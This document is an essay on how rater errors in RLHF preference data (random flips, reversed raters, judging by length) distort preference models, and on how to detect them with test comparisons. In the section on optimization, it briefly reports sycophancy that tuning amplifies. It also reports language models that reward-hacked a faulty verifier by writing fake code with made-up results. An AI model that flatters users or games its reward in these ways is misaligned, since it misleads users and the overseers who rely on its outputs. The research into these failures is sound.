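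Bai and colleagues later advised others to have raters pick the better response in both tasks, because conversations steered towards harm are poor material for teaching good behaviour. Using the same instruction in both tasks would also remove a source of misreading.

### Summaries that copied the original

In OpenAI's 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues concluded that raters had judged something other than what the researchers intended. The team trained one model to summarise Reddit posts and another to summarise news articles, using raters supplied by Scale AI. The instructions called for useful, accurate summaries that made sense on their own and warned against information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying.

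The models learned to copy whole sentences, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the original to the human-written summary, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% of the time for news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues thought that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, since a copied sentence is usually true to the article and spotting one is much faster than checking a paraphrase. The test was a reasonable one. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a conventionally trained model that paraphrased more. Copying was still the wrong criterion,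 because the researchers wanted good summaries and accuracy was only part of that.

They also measured agreement on 100 comparisons from each of two tasks. Five raters had already answered each comparison, though this overlap had not been used until then, and two researchers now answered each one too.

| Chance of picking the same response out of four | Cheerful text | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
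| Random picks | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

On the Reddit summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the researchers. A criterion that raters shared and researchers did not would have this effect. On the cheerful text, raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as with one another, so the low agreement there looks more like noise. The Reddit gap is suggestive at best, given the margins of error. (The main text of the paper gives the figures for two raters as if they were for a researcher and a rater. The table follows the detailed appendix.)

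Scale AI's checks may have helped the mistake persist. The company taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected comparisons on which they agreed, and used these as hidden *test comparisons* for everyone else. The researchers' own labels served as a check only some of the time. If the trusted raters favoured copying, other raters would have scored better on the test by favouring it too. Labels also went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so the preference model might already have learned from a poor rater's work by the time Scale AI identified that rater.

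A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded with two changes. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time for checking. They also worked closely with the raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback, answering questions in a shared chat room, and sometimes discussing disagreements by video call. In the new instructions, they listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, and explained that there were no firm rules for trading one against another and that raters would learn this through practice.

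After these changes, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of summaries, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Over the whole training set, estimated agreement between raters and researchers was 73%, ranging from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the strongest on the easiest. These figures are not comparable with those from 2019, because raters now chose between two summaries instead of four and would have agreed half the time by guessing. The models and instructions had also changed, so the effect of the closer contact cannot be isolated. To check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues included the same type of comparison in most batches and found that raters' preferences stayed roughly constant.

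Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters, like the 2019 raters, preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. The human summaries of news articles may simply have been weak, in which case the 2019 raters were right about them. On Reddit posts, however, simple extracts did poorly with the new raters, whereas the 2019 raters had overwhelmingly preferred the opening sentences. The two projects filtered the posts differently and set different length limits, but the contrast supports the view that the earlier raters had misjudged the Reddit summaries.

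### How many of Anthropic's labels look wrong

Anthropic published much of the data from its 2022 project, and researchers have used it heavily ever since. Several groups have examined how reliable the labels are.

For each label, Yeh and colleagues counted how many of eight preference models gave a higher score to the response that the human had preferred. The models ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark for preference models.

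| Models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

More than 25% of the labels therefore had the support of three models or fewer, though they were not necessarily wrong. To find the reasons for the disagreement, the researchers drew 40 comparisons from each row, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three people judged each comparison afresh and explained their answers. Unlike the original raters, they could also say that both responses were good or both were bad.

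The clearest errors were among the labels that no model supported. For example, a user said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other suggestions. The original rater preferred a response that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. When the new majority also rejected such a label, Yeh and colleagues attributed the disagreement to mislabeling in 64% of cases. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, wrong or irrelevant. The remaining 18% came from subjective questions and from differences over which qualities mattered or how much.

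The 64% is a rough estimate. The published percentages fit 21 mislabeled cases out of 33, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. Later in the paper, Yeh and colleagues describe the figure as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group, which they did not measure. If 21 of the 40 sampled comparisons were mislabeled, and the sample was typical, clear mistakes in this group would make up just under 4% of the whole dataset. That is far below 25%, although there must be some mistakes in the other groups too. The researchers then built an automatic cleaning method from these results.

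The table also provides a rough way to look for reversals in the harmfulness task. When all eight models agreed on a comparison, they contradicted the human label 14% of the time for helpfulness and 26% of the time for harmlessness. Raters who had the harmfulness question backwards would raise the second figure, but so would preference models that reward helpful answers to harmful requests, or pairs in which both responses were bad and the rater had to pick one. The gap would justify checking individual raters, but the published data doesn't identify them.

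Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, approached the same dataset from another direction. They took a small preference model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and compared its scores before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. Training raised its agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%. On the other 26% of pairs, the trained model still scored the rejected response higher. (The abstract ties the 26% to pairs on which an AI labeler disagreed with the humans, but in the body of the paper it covers the whole dataset.)

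The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo mark which responses were helpful and harmless. Its marks favoured the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the preference model had agreed with the humans both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the preference model had disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues took this as a sign that the preference model's failure to fit some of its training labels was partly due to the data. An analysis of features such as eloquence and tone also suggested this.

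Bad labels would explain the pattern, but so would a weakness that the two models share. If both tend to miss a subtle harm that a careful human notices, they will agree with each other and be wrong. The researchers also contradict themselves about how they turned GPT-4 Turbo's marks into a preference. They write that they put helpfulness above harmlessness, but in their example the less helpful but less harmful response wins. Which criterion they put first could affect many of the harmlessness pairs.

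### What "harmless" responses looked like

Chehbouni and colleagues read the data themselves instead of using AI judges. After working out categories on 400 conversations, they classified about 4,200 of the responses that raters had preferred in the harmlessness data, a tenth of the total. They found 11.8% acceptable because the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing gibberish or not understanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

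These numbers reflect the responses on offer more than the raters. A rater who prefers gibberish to directions for a crime has followed the rating instructions correctly. Chehbouni and colleagues similarly attribute the harmful 43.7% to raters having to choose between two harmful responses, with the less harmful one recorded as "harmless".

However, a reversal would also label a harmful response "harmless" in the data. Telling the two apart requires reading the rejected response as well, but the categories depended only on the preferred one. One of the researchers classified each conversation once, so there is no measure of how consistently they applied the categories. The researchers mainly criticized Anthropic for giving raters no definition of harm and for grouping very different problems together. The audit supports this criticism better than it supports any estimate of rater error.

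### Crowdworkers and experts on the same comparisons

An audit that measures human labels against AI models inherits the models' blind spots. Comparing two groups of people avoids this. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used the dataset to measure how often the two groups disagreed.

The experts disagreed with each other on half the comparisons, so the "expert view" often depended on how one broke the tie. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. In these, the crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties as a verdict, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous comparisons are probably easier than average. Across all of MultiPref, the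 figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule. On 246 similar cases from MT-Bench, another set of human judgements, the benchmark's authors and outside experts picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Despite these differences, Jha found that both groups' labels ranked the six language models in the dataset in the same order, because opposite choices on individual comparisons largely cancelled out. He estimated that with ten models, switching groups would have changed the order of at least two of them 86% of the time. A preference model benefits less from this cancelling because it learns from the individual labels.

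The comparison shows that hiring different people changes a noticeable share of labels, even when the two raters in each group agree with each other. It does not show which group followed the instructions. Two crowdworkers can both prefer a longer answer to a more accurate one, and two experts can both give weight to a technical detail that the guidelines never mention. The groups may also have different values.

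Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. He suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' habits from their training data, but he could not check this. If he is right, audits that rely on AI models will tend to miss common crowdworker mistakes.

### The missing names

Suppose ten raters label 1,000 comparisons each, and an auditor finds that 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Each rater may have made 100 scattered mistakes, or one rater may have reversed every answer while the other nine made no mistakes. The two cases can look identical in a file that contains only prompts and responses, but anyone could tell them apart by counting each rater's errors if the file also had a column of rater numbers.

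Anthropic's published comparisons don't identify the rater, so Yeh and colleagues could establish that someone had mislabeled the board-game question but not whether the same person had mislabeled others. Anthropic must have kept track of its raters, since Bai and colleagues could pick out the most prolific ones. Other public datasets vary in what rater information they include.

| Dataset | Rater identities | Overlap |
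|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | No | One published label per comparison |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Only combined scores |
| PRISM | Yes | None, as each conversation has one participant |
| MT-Bench human judgements | Yes | Authors and outside experts both judged 292 cases |
| MultiPref | Yes | Four raters on each of 10,461 comparisons |

Jha had hoped to include HelpSteer2 and PRISM in his study. He could not use HelpSteer2 because its raters' identities had been discarded. He gives the same reason for PRISM, but the problem there is that no two people rated the same thing, so raters cannot be compared with one another. An auditor could still check whether a PRISM participant contradicts themselves, or compare their scores with an AI model's. MultiPref allows the more direct test that identified the tenth rater, which measures each person's average agreement with the others.

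## How a misreading distorts a preference model

Developers usually train a preference model on the same kind of file that the auditors had, which doesn't include rater numbers. The model has to fit every rater's labels with one score per response. How much a misreading distorts those scores often depends more on which comparisons are mislabeled than on how many.

For two responses A and B, let Δ be the gap r(A) − r(B) that the preference model would learn if every rater followed the instructions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who follow the instructions pick A with probability σ(Δ). Random slips, reversals and wrong criteria each change this probability differently.

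### Random flips

Suppose chance flips each label with probability ε, whatever the responses contain. The probability that the file lists A as "chosen" becomes

P = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

A preference model that fits this comparison alone learns a gap of ln(P / (1 − P)). With 20% flips, the gaps shrink.

| True gap Δ | A chosen, no flips | A chosen, 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
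| 0.4 | 60% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 |

P cannot exceed 1 − ε, however obvious the better response is, so the learned gap stays below ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here. The better response still gets the higher score as long as ε is less than one half. At exactly one half, every comparison looks like a coin toss, and above that the worse response gets the higher score.

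The last stage of training tunes a language model on the preference model's scores. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if the preference model ranks all responses correctly, optimal tuning improves the language model on its starting point, even if the gaps between the scores are wrong.

Some consistent mistakes do no more damage than random flips. For example, a rater might always pick the response on the left. If the software shuffles the positions, the left-hand response is the better one half the time, so this rater's labels are as uninformative as coin tosses. If one rater in ten does this, 5% of the labels are flipped. Nishimori and colleagues show more generally that one-sided errors of this kind are equivalent to symmetric ones. Their example of a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers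 to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality, fits less well, because a preference model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style but never learns which response was on the left.

### Reversed raters

Now suppose that a share ρ of raters reverse every answer and that the software assigns comparisons at random. Then

P = (1 − ρ)σ(Δ) + ρσ(−Δ).

This is the formula for random flips with ρ in place of ε, so one reversed rater in ten has the same effect as 10% random flips. The model still ranks responses in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. A developer who notices this will probably blame carelessness and never look for the one person who needs the instruction explained again.

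The result depends on random assignment, and companies often assign work by language or expertise. Suppose that 10% of a dataset is in Portuguese and that a reversed rater labels 80% of that part. Only 8% of all labels are reversed, which would hardly matter if they were spread evenly. Within the Portuguese data, however, a comparison with a true gap of 1 now has

P = 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.36.

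The preference model can detect from the prompt that the conversation is in Portuguese, so it can learn to score worse responses higher in that language alone. This would barely show in overall accuracy. If the model agreed with correct labels 73% of the time in other languages and 27% of the time in Portuguese, its overall accuracy would be 68%. In practice, what the model learns from the other languages may weaken the reversal.

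### Raters who judge something else

With a wrong criterion, the order can flip even when assignment is random and most raters are right. Let Δr be the gap on the quality that the instructions ask for, and Δg the gap on the quality that a share ρ of raters judge instead. Then

P = (1 − ρ)σ(Δr) + ρσ(Δg).

Suppose the instructions ask for accuracy and one rater in five judges length. Response A is slightly more accurate (Δr = 0.4), but B is much longer (Δg = −3). Then

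P = 0.8 × 0.599 + 0.2 × 0.047 ≈ 0.49.

The preference model now scores the less accurate response higher. If 20% of the labels had been flipped at random instead, P would have been about 0.56 and the more accurate response would still have scored higher. Random flips move every probability towards one half but never past it, while raters who judge length move it towards the response they prefer and can move it past one half.

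How many such raters it takes depends on how close the comparison is. The order flips once ρ exceeds

(σ(Δr) − ½) / (σ(Δr) − σ(Δg)).

| True gap Δr | Accuracy raters who pick A | Share of length raters that flips the order (Δg = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 18% |
| 1 | 73% | 34% |
| 2 | 88% | 46% |

Close comparisons are therefore the most vulnerable, and preference datasets contain many of them.

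When accuracy and length favour the same response, the length raters make the learned gap too large. If B were the shorter response in the example (Δg = 3), P would be 0.67 and the learned gap would be 0.71 instead of 0.4. For small gaps, the learned gap is roughly (1 − ρ)Δr + ρΔg, so the preference model behaves as if all raters had been told to judge by a mixture of accuracy and length.

### Why more data does not help

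A developer who suspects noise may buy more labels. Suppose the developer collects n labels on comparisons like the one above and uses the majority label.

| | Chance of the right order, n = 100 | Chance of the right order, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% random flips (P = 0.56) | about 88% | almost 100% |
| 20% of raters judge length (P = 0.49) | about 41% | about 1% |

More labels make the majority a better estimate of P, so if P is on the wrong side of one half, adding labels only makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

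Testing the preference model on held-out labels from the same raters doesn't solve the problem. On these comparisons, a model that correctly ranks A first would agree with 49% of the held-out labels and one that ranks B first would agree with 51%, so a developer choosing between them by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong model.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, demonstrated this effect in simulations long before RLHF. They generated 3,000 examples, each with one five-valued feature and one of five true labels, and simulated a coder who made mistakes in labeling them. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the coder's labels and tested it on the other 1,000 examples against both the coder's labels and the true ones. They repeated this for eight strengths of the relationship between feature and label, and for 200 levels of error at which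 the kappa between two similar coders ranged from 0 to 1.

When the coder's mistakes were random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the coder's, because it hadn't learned the mistakes but the coder's test labels still contained them. When the coder overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score against the coder's labels was then higher than its real accuracy when kappa was below a threshold. The threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly. For moderate and strong relationships, it was within the range of 0.67 to 0.8 that the field considered tolerable, and for the weakest it could be above 0.8.

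InstructGPT's agreement rate, converted earlier to a kappa of about 0.45, is below all of these turning points. The thresholds do not apply directly to preference data, because preference raters usually choose between two responses and their mistakes may have a different pattern. But the simulations undermine the idea that a respectable kappa makes data safe for training, since two coders who overuse the same label agree more often as a result.

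### One score for several readings

The formulas above treat each comparison separately. But a preference model gives each response a single score that has to fit all of that response's comparisons at once, which can increase the effect of a minority's misreading.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the effects of what they call *hidden context*, which is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and mood, and the question the rater was answering. They point out that raters who interpret the instructions differently may be labeling by different objectives without anyone recording it.

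Their main theorem is that a preference model trained on such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater picks it over another response. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfectly flexible model and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs.

For example, suppose four responses to one question rank A, B, C, D by accuracy and B, C, D, A by length. Suppose also that every rater applies one of these rules consistently, but 30% of them apply the wrong one.

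| Response | Average win rate, 30% judge length | Average win rate, 30% are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 77% | 57% |
| C | 43% | 43% |
| D | 10% | 30% |

With 30% reversed raters, the preference model still ranks the responses by accuracy. With 30% length raters, it ranks B first, although 70% of raters prefer A to B. B loses most of its comparisons with A, but it wins every comparison with C and D because both groups of raters prefer B to those responses. With ten responses arranged in the same way, more than 10% length raters would put B first.

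Real datasets often contain only one pair of responses per prompt. The averaging then happens across similar responses to different prompts, and the theorem holds only approximately at best. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if comparisons come without their context, no deterministic algorithm can always rank responses by their average value to raters, even with unlimited data.

They tested the effect on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained one preference model on each part and a third on both, then compared the scores each model gave to pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful response.

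| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful response about seven times as often as a model trained only on harmlessness, but less often than one trained only on helpfulness. The raters had been asked different questions, so this is not evidence of misreading, though the training file would look the same if everyone had been asked about harm and half had judged helpfulness instead.

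A preference model can also learn a compromise that suits none of the raters. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two raters choosing between coffees of different temperatures, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot, in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. A model that assumes all the labels came from one person learns to favor lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes. The raters' opposite choices cancel out, so large parts of the data look like indifference. Dumoulin and colleagues call the mistaken assumption *annotator misspecification*.

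They found the same failure with sentences. They simulated one rater who preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another who preferred 30 to 50, then tuned a language model on 32,768 comparisons, each labeled by one of the two at random. The tuned model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models trained only on short or only on long ones. In a control run, a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, and the language model learned to write both. So the failure came from pooling two raters, rather than from the variety of sentences they liked.

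Both raters in this simulation have legitimate tastes. If one of them had misread an instruction to prefer short sentences, the arithmetic would be the same, but the developer would want to correct that rater rather than try to satisfy both.

### Experiments that compare random and patterned errors

In 2025 and 2026, several groups deliberately corrupted preference data and measured the effect on language models. Of these experiments, one by Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, most closely resembles raters applying a wrong criterion. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO). They flipped labels at random in one condition, and in another chose which labels to flip by response length, so that the data favoured shorter responses.

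The same number of wrong labels reduced the model's accuracy far more when the errors followed a simple rule than when they were random. With 10% random flips, the trained model ranked 62.3% of the test pairs correctly. With 10% length-dependent flips, it ranked 51.7% correctly, hardly better than chance.

Weak length preferences in the original data could explain why flipping 10% of the labels was enough. If raters had chosen the longer response in 55% of comparisons, and all the flips were among those, the longer response would win only 45% after the flips. The data would then slightly favor shorter responses, and a model can apply that preference to every comparison. Cho and colleagues also found that at flip rates of 20% and above, a training method designed to tolerate noise did worse than ordinary DPO on the length-dependent flips.

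In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two preference models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's data after swapping the labels on either the clearest or the closest 30% of comparisons. Swapping the clearest left most of the signal intact, but swapping the closest nearly destroyed it. Compared with training on the original labels, swapping the close comparisons changed how the smaller model ordered 40% of test pairs, swapping the clear ones changed 23%, and fully random labels changed 44%.

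Wu swapped every label in the closest group of comparisons. The errors therefore fall on close calls, as they do when raters use a wrong criterion. But the swap is harsher, because raters who judge length would get many of those comparisons right. It also gives the model no rule like "longer is better" to learn.

*Unbiased Alignment* also concentrated flips on close pairs.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that a model tuned with DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset beat its starting point 68.7% of the time with 20% of labels flipped and 56.4% with 40% flipped. Nishimori and colleagues measured a milder decline for random flips on the same dataset, from 60.3% with no added flips to 55.5% with 40%. The two papers used different AI judges, so the contrast is only suggestive.

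Errors can also depend on content without doing more harm than random errors. In a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), label flips became more likely as a feature unrelated to the true preference increased. When the features followed a normal distribution, the model still learned the right direction, as it did with random flips. These flips probably cancelled out because they affected both good and bad responses with that feature. A rater who gets confused by computer code and reverses some of those answers would resemble this simulation, but a rater who always favours the response with code would not, because that rater's errors would all favour the same kind of response.

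### Why optimizing against the model enlarges the error

A distorted preference model causes most of its harm when the developer uses its scores to tune a language model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, in the ideal case, tuning multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The variable r is the response's score, and β measures how hard the developer optimizes.

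Suppose a language model pads 10% of its answers. The padding adds nothing, but the preference model scores padded answers one point higher than the rest because some raters judged answers by length.

| Optimization strength β | Padded answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

The preference model's error stays at one point, but the tuned model goes from padding occasionally to padding nearly always. More generally, Shapira and colleagues proved that tuning makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the original model's responses. A similar result holds for *best-of-N* selection, in which the developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

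They tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public preference models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

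The experiment confirms the amplification but does not trace the scores to particular raters. A rater might favour an agreeable answer because they want to be kind, because they share the user's mistake, or because they took "helpful" to mean "supportive". The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning where a program called a verifier scores each answer 0 or 1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that random verifier errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the rates at which the verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. If both rates equal ε, the factor is 1 − 2ε, as in the formula for random label flips. A language model can learn to trigger errors that depend on what it writes, but not random ones.

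*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models on arithmetic problems, using a verifier with deliberate random or systematic errors. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", performance levelled off below normal. When it accepted any answer containing "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write something like Python code followed by a made-up result instead of doing the arithmetic.

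The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because a trigger that is rare at first can become common once the model learns that it earns reward. Errors that only rejected good answers were less harmful. When the verifier rejected correct answers in one format, the models switched to another and caught up. This is less reassuring for preference data, because a rater who undervalues one response in a pair necessarily favours the other.

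### Where random noise does serious harm

Random flips preserve the order only if there are enough labels to detect it. A developer with a fixed budget loses the finer distinctions first. On close comparisons, flips at rate ε multiply the distance between P and one half by 1 − 2ε, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same certainty. That is 2.8 times at a 20% flip rate, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

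Wu measured the shrinkage in trained preference models and found that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of pairs were randomly swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts halving at 25% for small gaps and at a lower percentage for large ones. Accuracy was much less sensitive to swaps. In the smaller model, swapping 10% of pairs lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, and it stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a considerable loss of signal.

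Random noise also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped, even though no rater had introduced a new preference for length. A plausible explanation is that the model can still learn a simple feature like length when there is too much noise to learn subtler ones. Random errors can therefore make a preference model look as if its raters had used the wrong criterion.

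The corrupted models also became worse at selecting responses. Wu generated 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted models to pick the best, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more candidates shrank as the swap rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. Even then, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so the selection appeared to be working.

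Random noise is a worse problem than a consistent misreading of how strong a preference each rating expresses. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained preference models on ratings such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Systematically shifting the strength of the ratings did little harm, probably because their method learns from the data where one rating ends and the next begins. Random labels did more harm, with accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark falling from 80.4% when 25% of labels were random to 75.7% when 50% were. A rater who calls every small difference "significant" may therefore do less damage than one who sometimes guesses, as long as the training method can adjust to the shifted scale.

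## Detecting a misreading with test comparisons, repeats and stated reasons

A preference model can learn a misreading with little change in its measured accuracy, so a developer has to examine the raters to find it. The most direct way is to give each rater some test comparisons. The developer can also show raters the same comparison twice, ask them to explain their choices, or have raters who disagree discuss a case.

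### Building a test for a particular misreading

The obvious test is a comparison in which one response is better in every respect, so nobody can dispute the answer. This exposes raters who have the instruction reversed, but a rater who judges length instead of accuracy will still pass if the better response is also longer.

To find that rater, the developer needs pairs for which the instructions and the suspected rule favor different responses. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One response is "100 °C", and the other explains in three friendly sentences that the answer is 90 °C. A rater who follows the instructions picks the first, and a rater who judges by length picks the second. The same approach works for other misreadings.

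| Suspected misreading | Test comparison | Answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | One response is better in every respect | The worse response |
| Length instead of accuracy | A short correct response and a long one with a factual error | The long response |
| Shifted scale | Two responses that differ in a trivial detail | "A is much better" |
| Missed exception | A low-stakes request, with one very helpful response and one slightly safer but useless response | The safer response |
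| Wrong scope: the whole conversation instead of the last reply | One conversation that is strong until a bad last reply, and one that is weak until a good last reply | The conversation with the bad last reply |

The developer has to write these tests deliberately. If an exception applies to one comparison in twenty, a random sample of ten comparisons from ordinary work has a 60% chance of containing no case of it.

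A wrong answer to the boiling-point question could also mean that the rater doesn't know the fact. The developer can check this by adding pairs of similar difficulty in which the accurate response is longer.

| Rater | Accurate response is longer | Accurate response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | Right | Right |
| Reverses them | Wrong | Wrong |
| Judges length | Right | Wrong |
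| Guesses | Right half the time | Right half the time |

A rater who picks the longer response and a rater who guesses both get about half of the tests right, so the developer has to score pairs where the accurate response is longer separately from pairs where it is shorter. With five pairs of each kind, the developer could flag anyone who gets at least four of the first kind right and at most one of the second. This would flag 84% of raters who pick the longer response nine times in ten, 3.5% of guessers, and 0.5% of raters who are 80% accurate on both kinds. The test would not reliably find a rater who judges by confident tone, because the developer has to suspect a rule before writing pairs that test for it.

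Raters also learn from the mix of correct answers in test items. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had Mechanical Turk workers sort search results into four categories, and explained the right answer whenever a worker got a test item wrong. About 83% of the real results belonged in the category "Not Matching". The mix of test answers varied across five groups of workers. In one group, 84% of the test answers were "Not Matching", so a worker who always gave that answer would have passed most of the tests. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group with the most even mix, compared with 85% in the group whose mix resembled that of the real results. Only 17 to 37 workers per group passed the training, so the difference could be due to chance. But if the longer response is correct in most of a developer's tests,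 feedback on those tests could teach an honest rater to judge by length.

### Ten test comparisons

Suppose a rater answers ten test comparisons, each correctly with probability p and independently of the others. The chance of two or fewer correct answers is

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸.

The table shows this chance, and the chances for two looser cutoffs, for an accurate rater, a rater who guesses, and a rater who would be 80% accurate if they didn't reverse every answer.

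| Chance of getting each test right | 2 or fewer right | 3 or fewer right | 4 or fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (accurate) | 0.008% | 0.09% | 0.6% |
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 17% | 38% |
| 20% (reversed) | 68% | 88% | 97% |

The reversed rater is about 4,000 times as likely as the accurate rater to score exactly two, but only about seven times as likely as the guesser. If guessers are seven times as common as reversed raters, a rater with that score is about equally likely to be either.

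The cutoff matters more when a developer screens hundreds of people. Suppose 480 of 500 raters are accurate, 15 guess and 5 are reversed. With a cutoff of two, the developer can expect to flag three or four reversed raters, about one guesser and almost certainly no accurate raters. With a cutoff of four, the developer would probably flag all five reversed raters, but also about six guessers and three accurate raters. If the developer repeated the test every week for a year, the looser cutoff would produce about 160 false alarms among the accurate raters, compared with two for the stricter one.

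These figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. If accurate raters got only 65% of them right, their chance of scoring two or fewer would rise to 0.5%, about sixty times as high. Related questions can also cause false alarms, since a rater who knows no chemistry may get all the chemistry tests wrong.

Hidden tests also take time to build up. If they make up 5% of the work, as they did in *Reward Lightning*, a rater completes 200 comparisons to answer ten tests. A developer can put more tests at the start, or use a *sequential test*, a statistical method that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With the accuracy rates above, each wrong answer multiplies the odds that a rater is reversed rather than accurate by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each right answer divides them by 4, so the developer only needs to track the difference between the number of wrong and right answers.

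For example, the developer could flag a rater once wrong answers outnumber right ones by four, and clear the rater once right answers lead by four. The chance of flagging an accurate rater is then 1/(1 + 4⁴), or about 0.4%, and the chance of clearing a reversed one is the same. Either kind of rater needs 6.6 tests on average, whereas a fixed number of tests would have to be 15 for similar error rates. A guesser takes 16 tests on average and is as likely to be flagged as cleared. The developer should therefore give flagged raters a second set of tests before deciding that they have reversed the instruction and retraining them.

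Writing good test comparisons takes expert time, which is one reason developers also estimate raters' accuracy from overlapping labels, without known answers.

### Comprehension quizzes and attention checks

A developer can try to prevent a misreading by testing raters' understanding before they start. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The task's official guidelines contain some unexpected rules. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official does not automatically count as living in the city.

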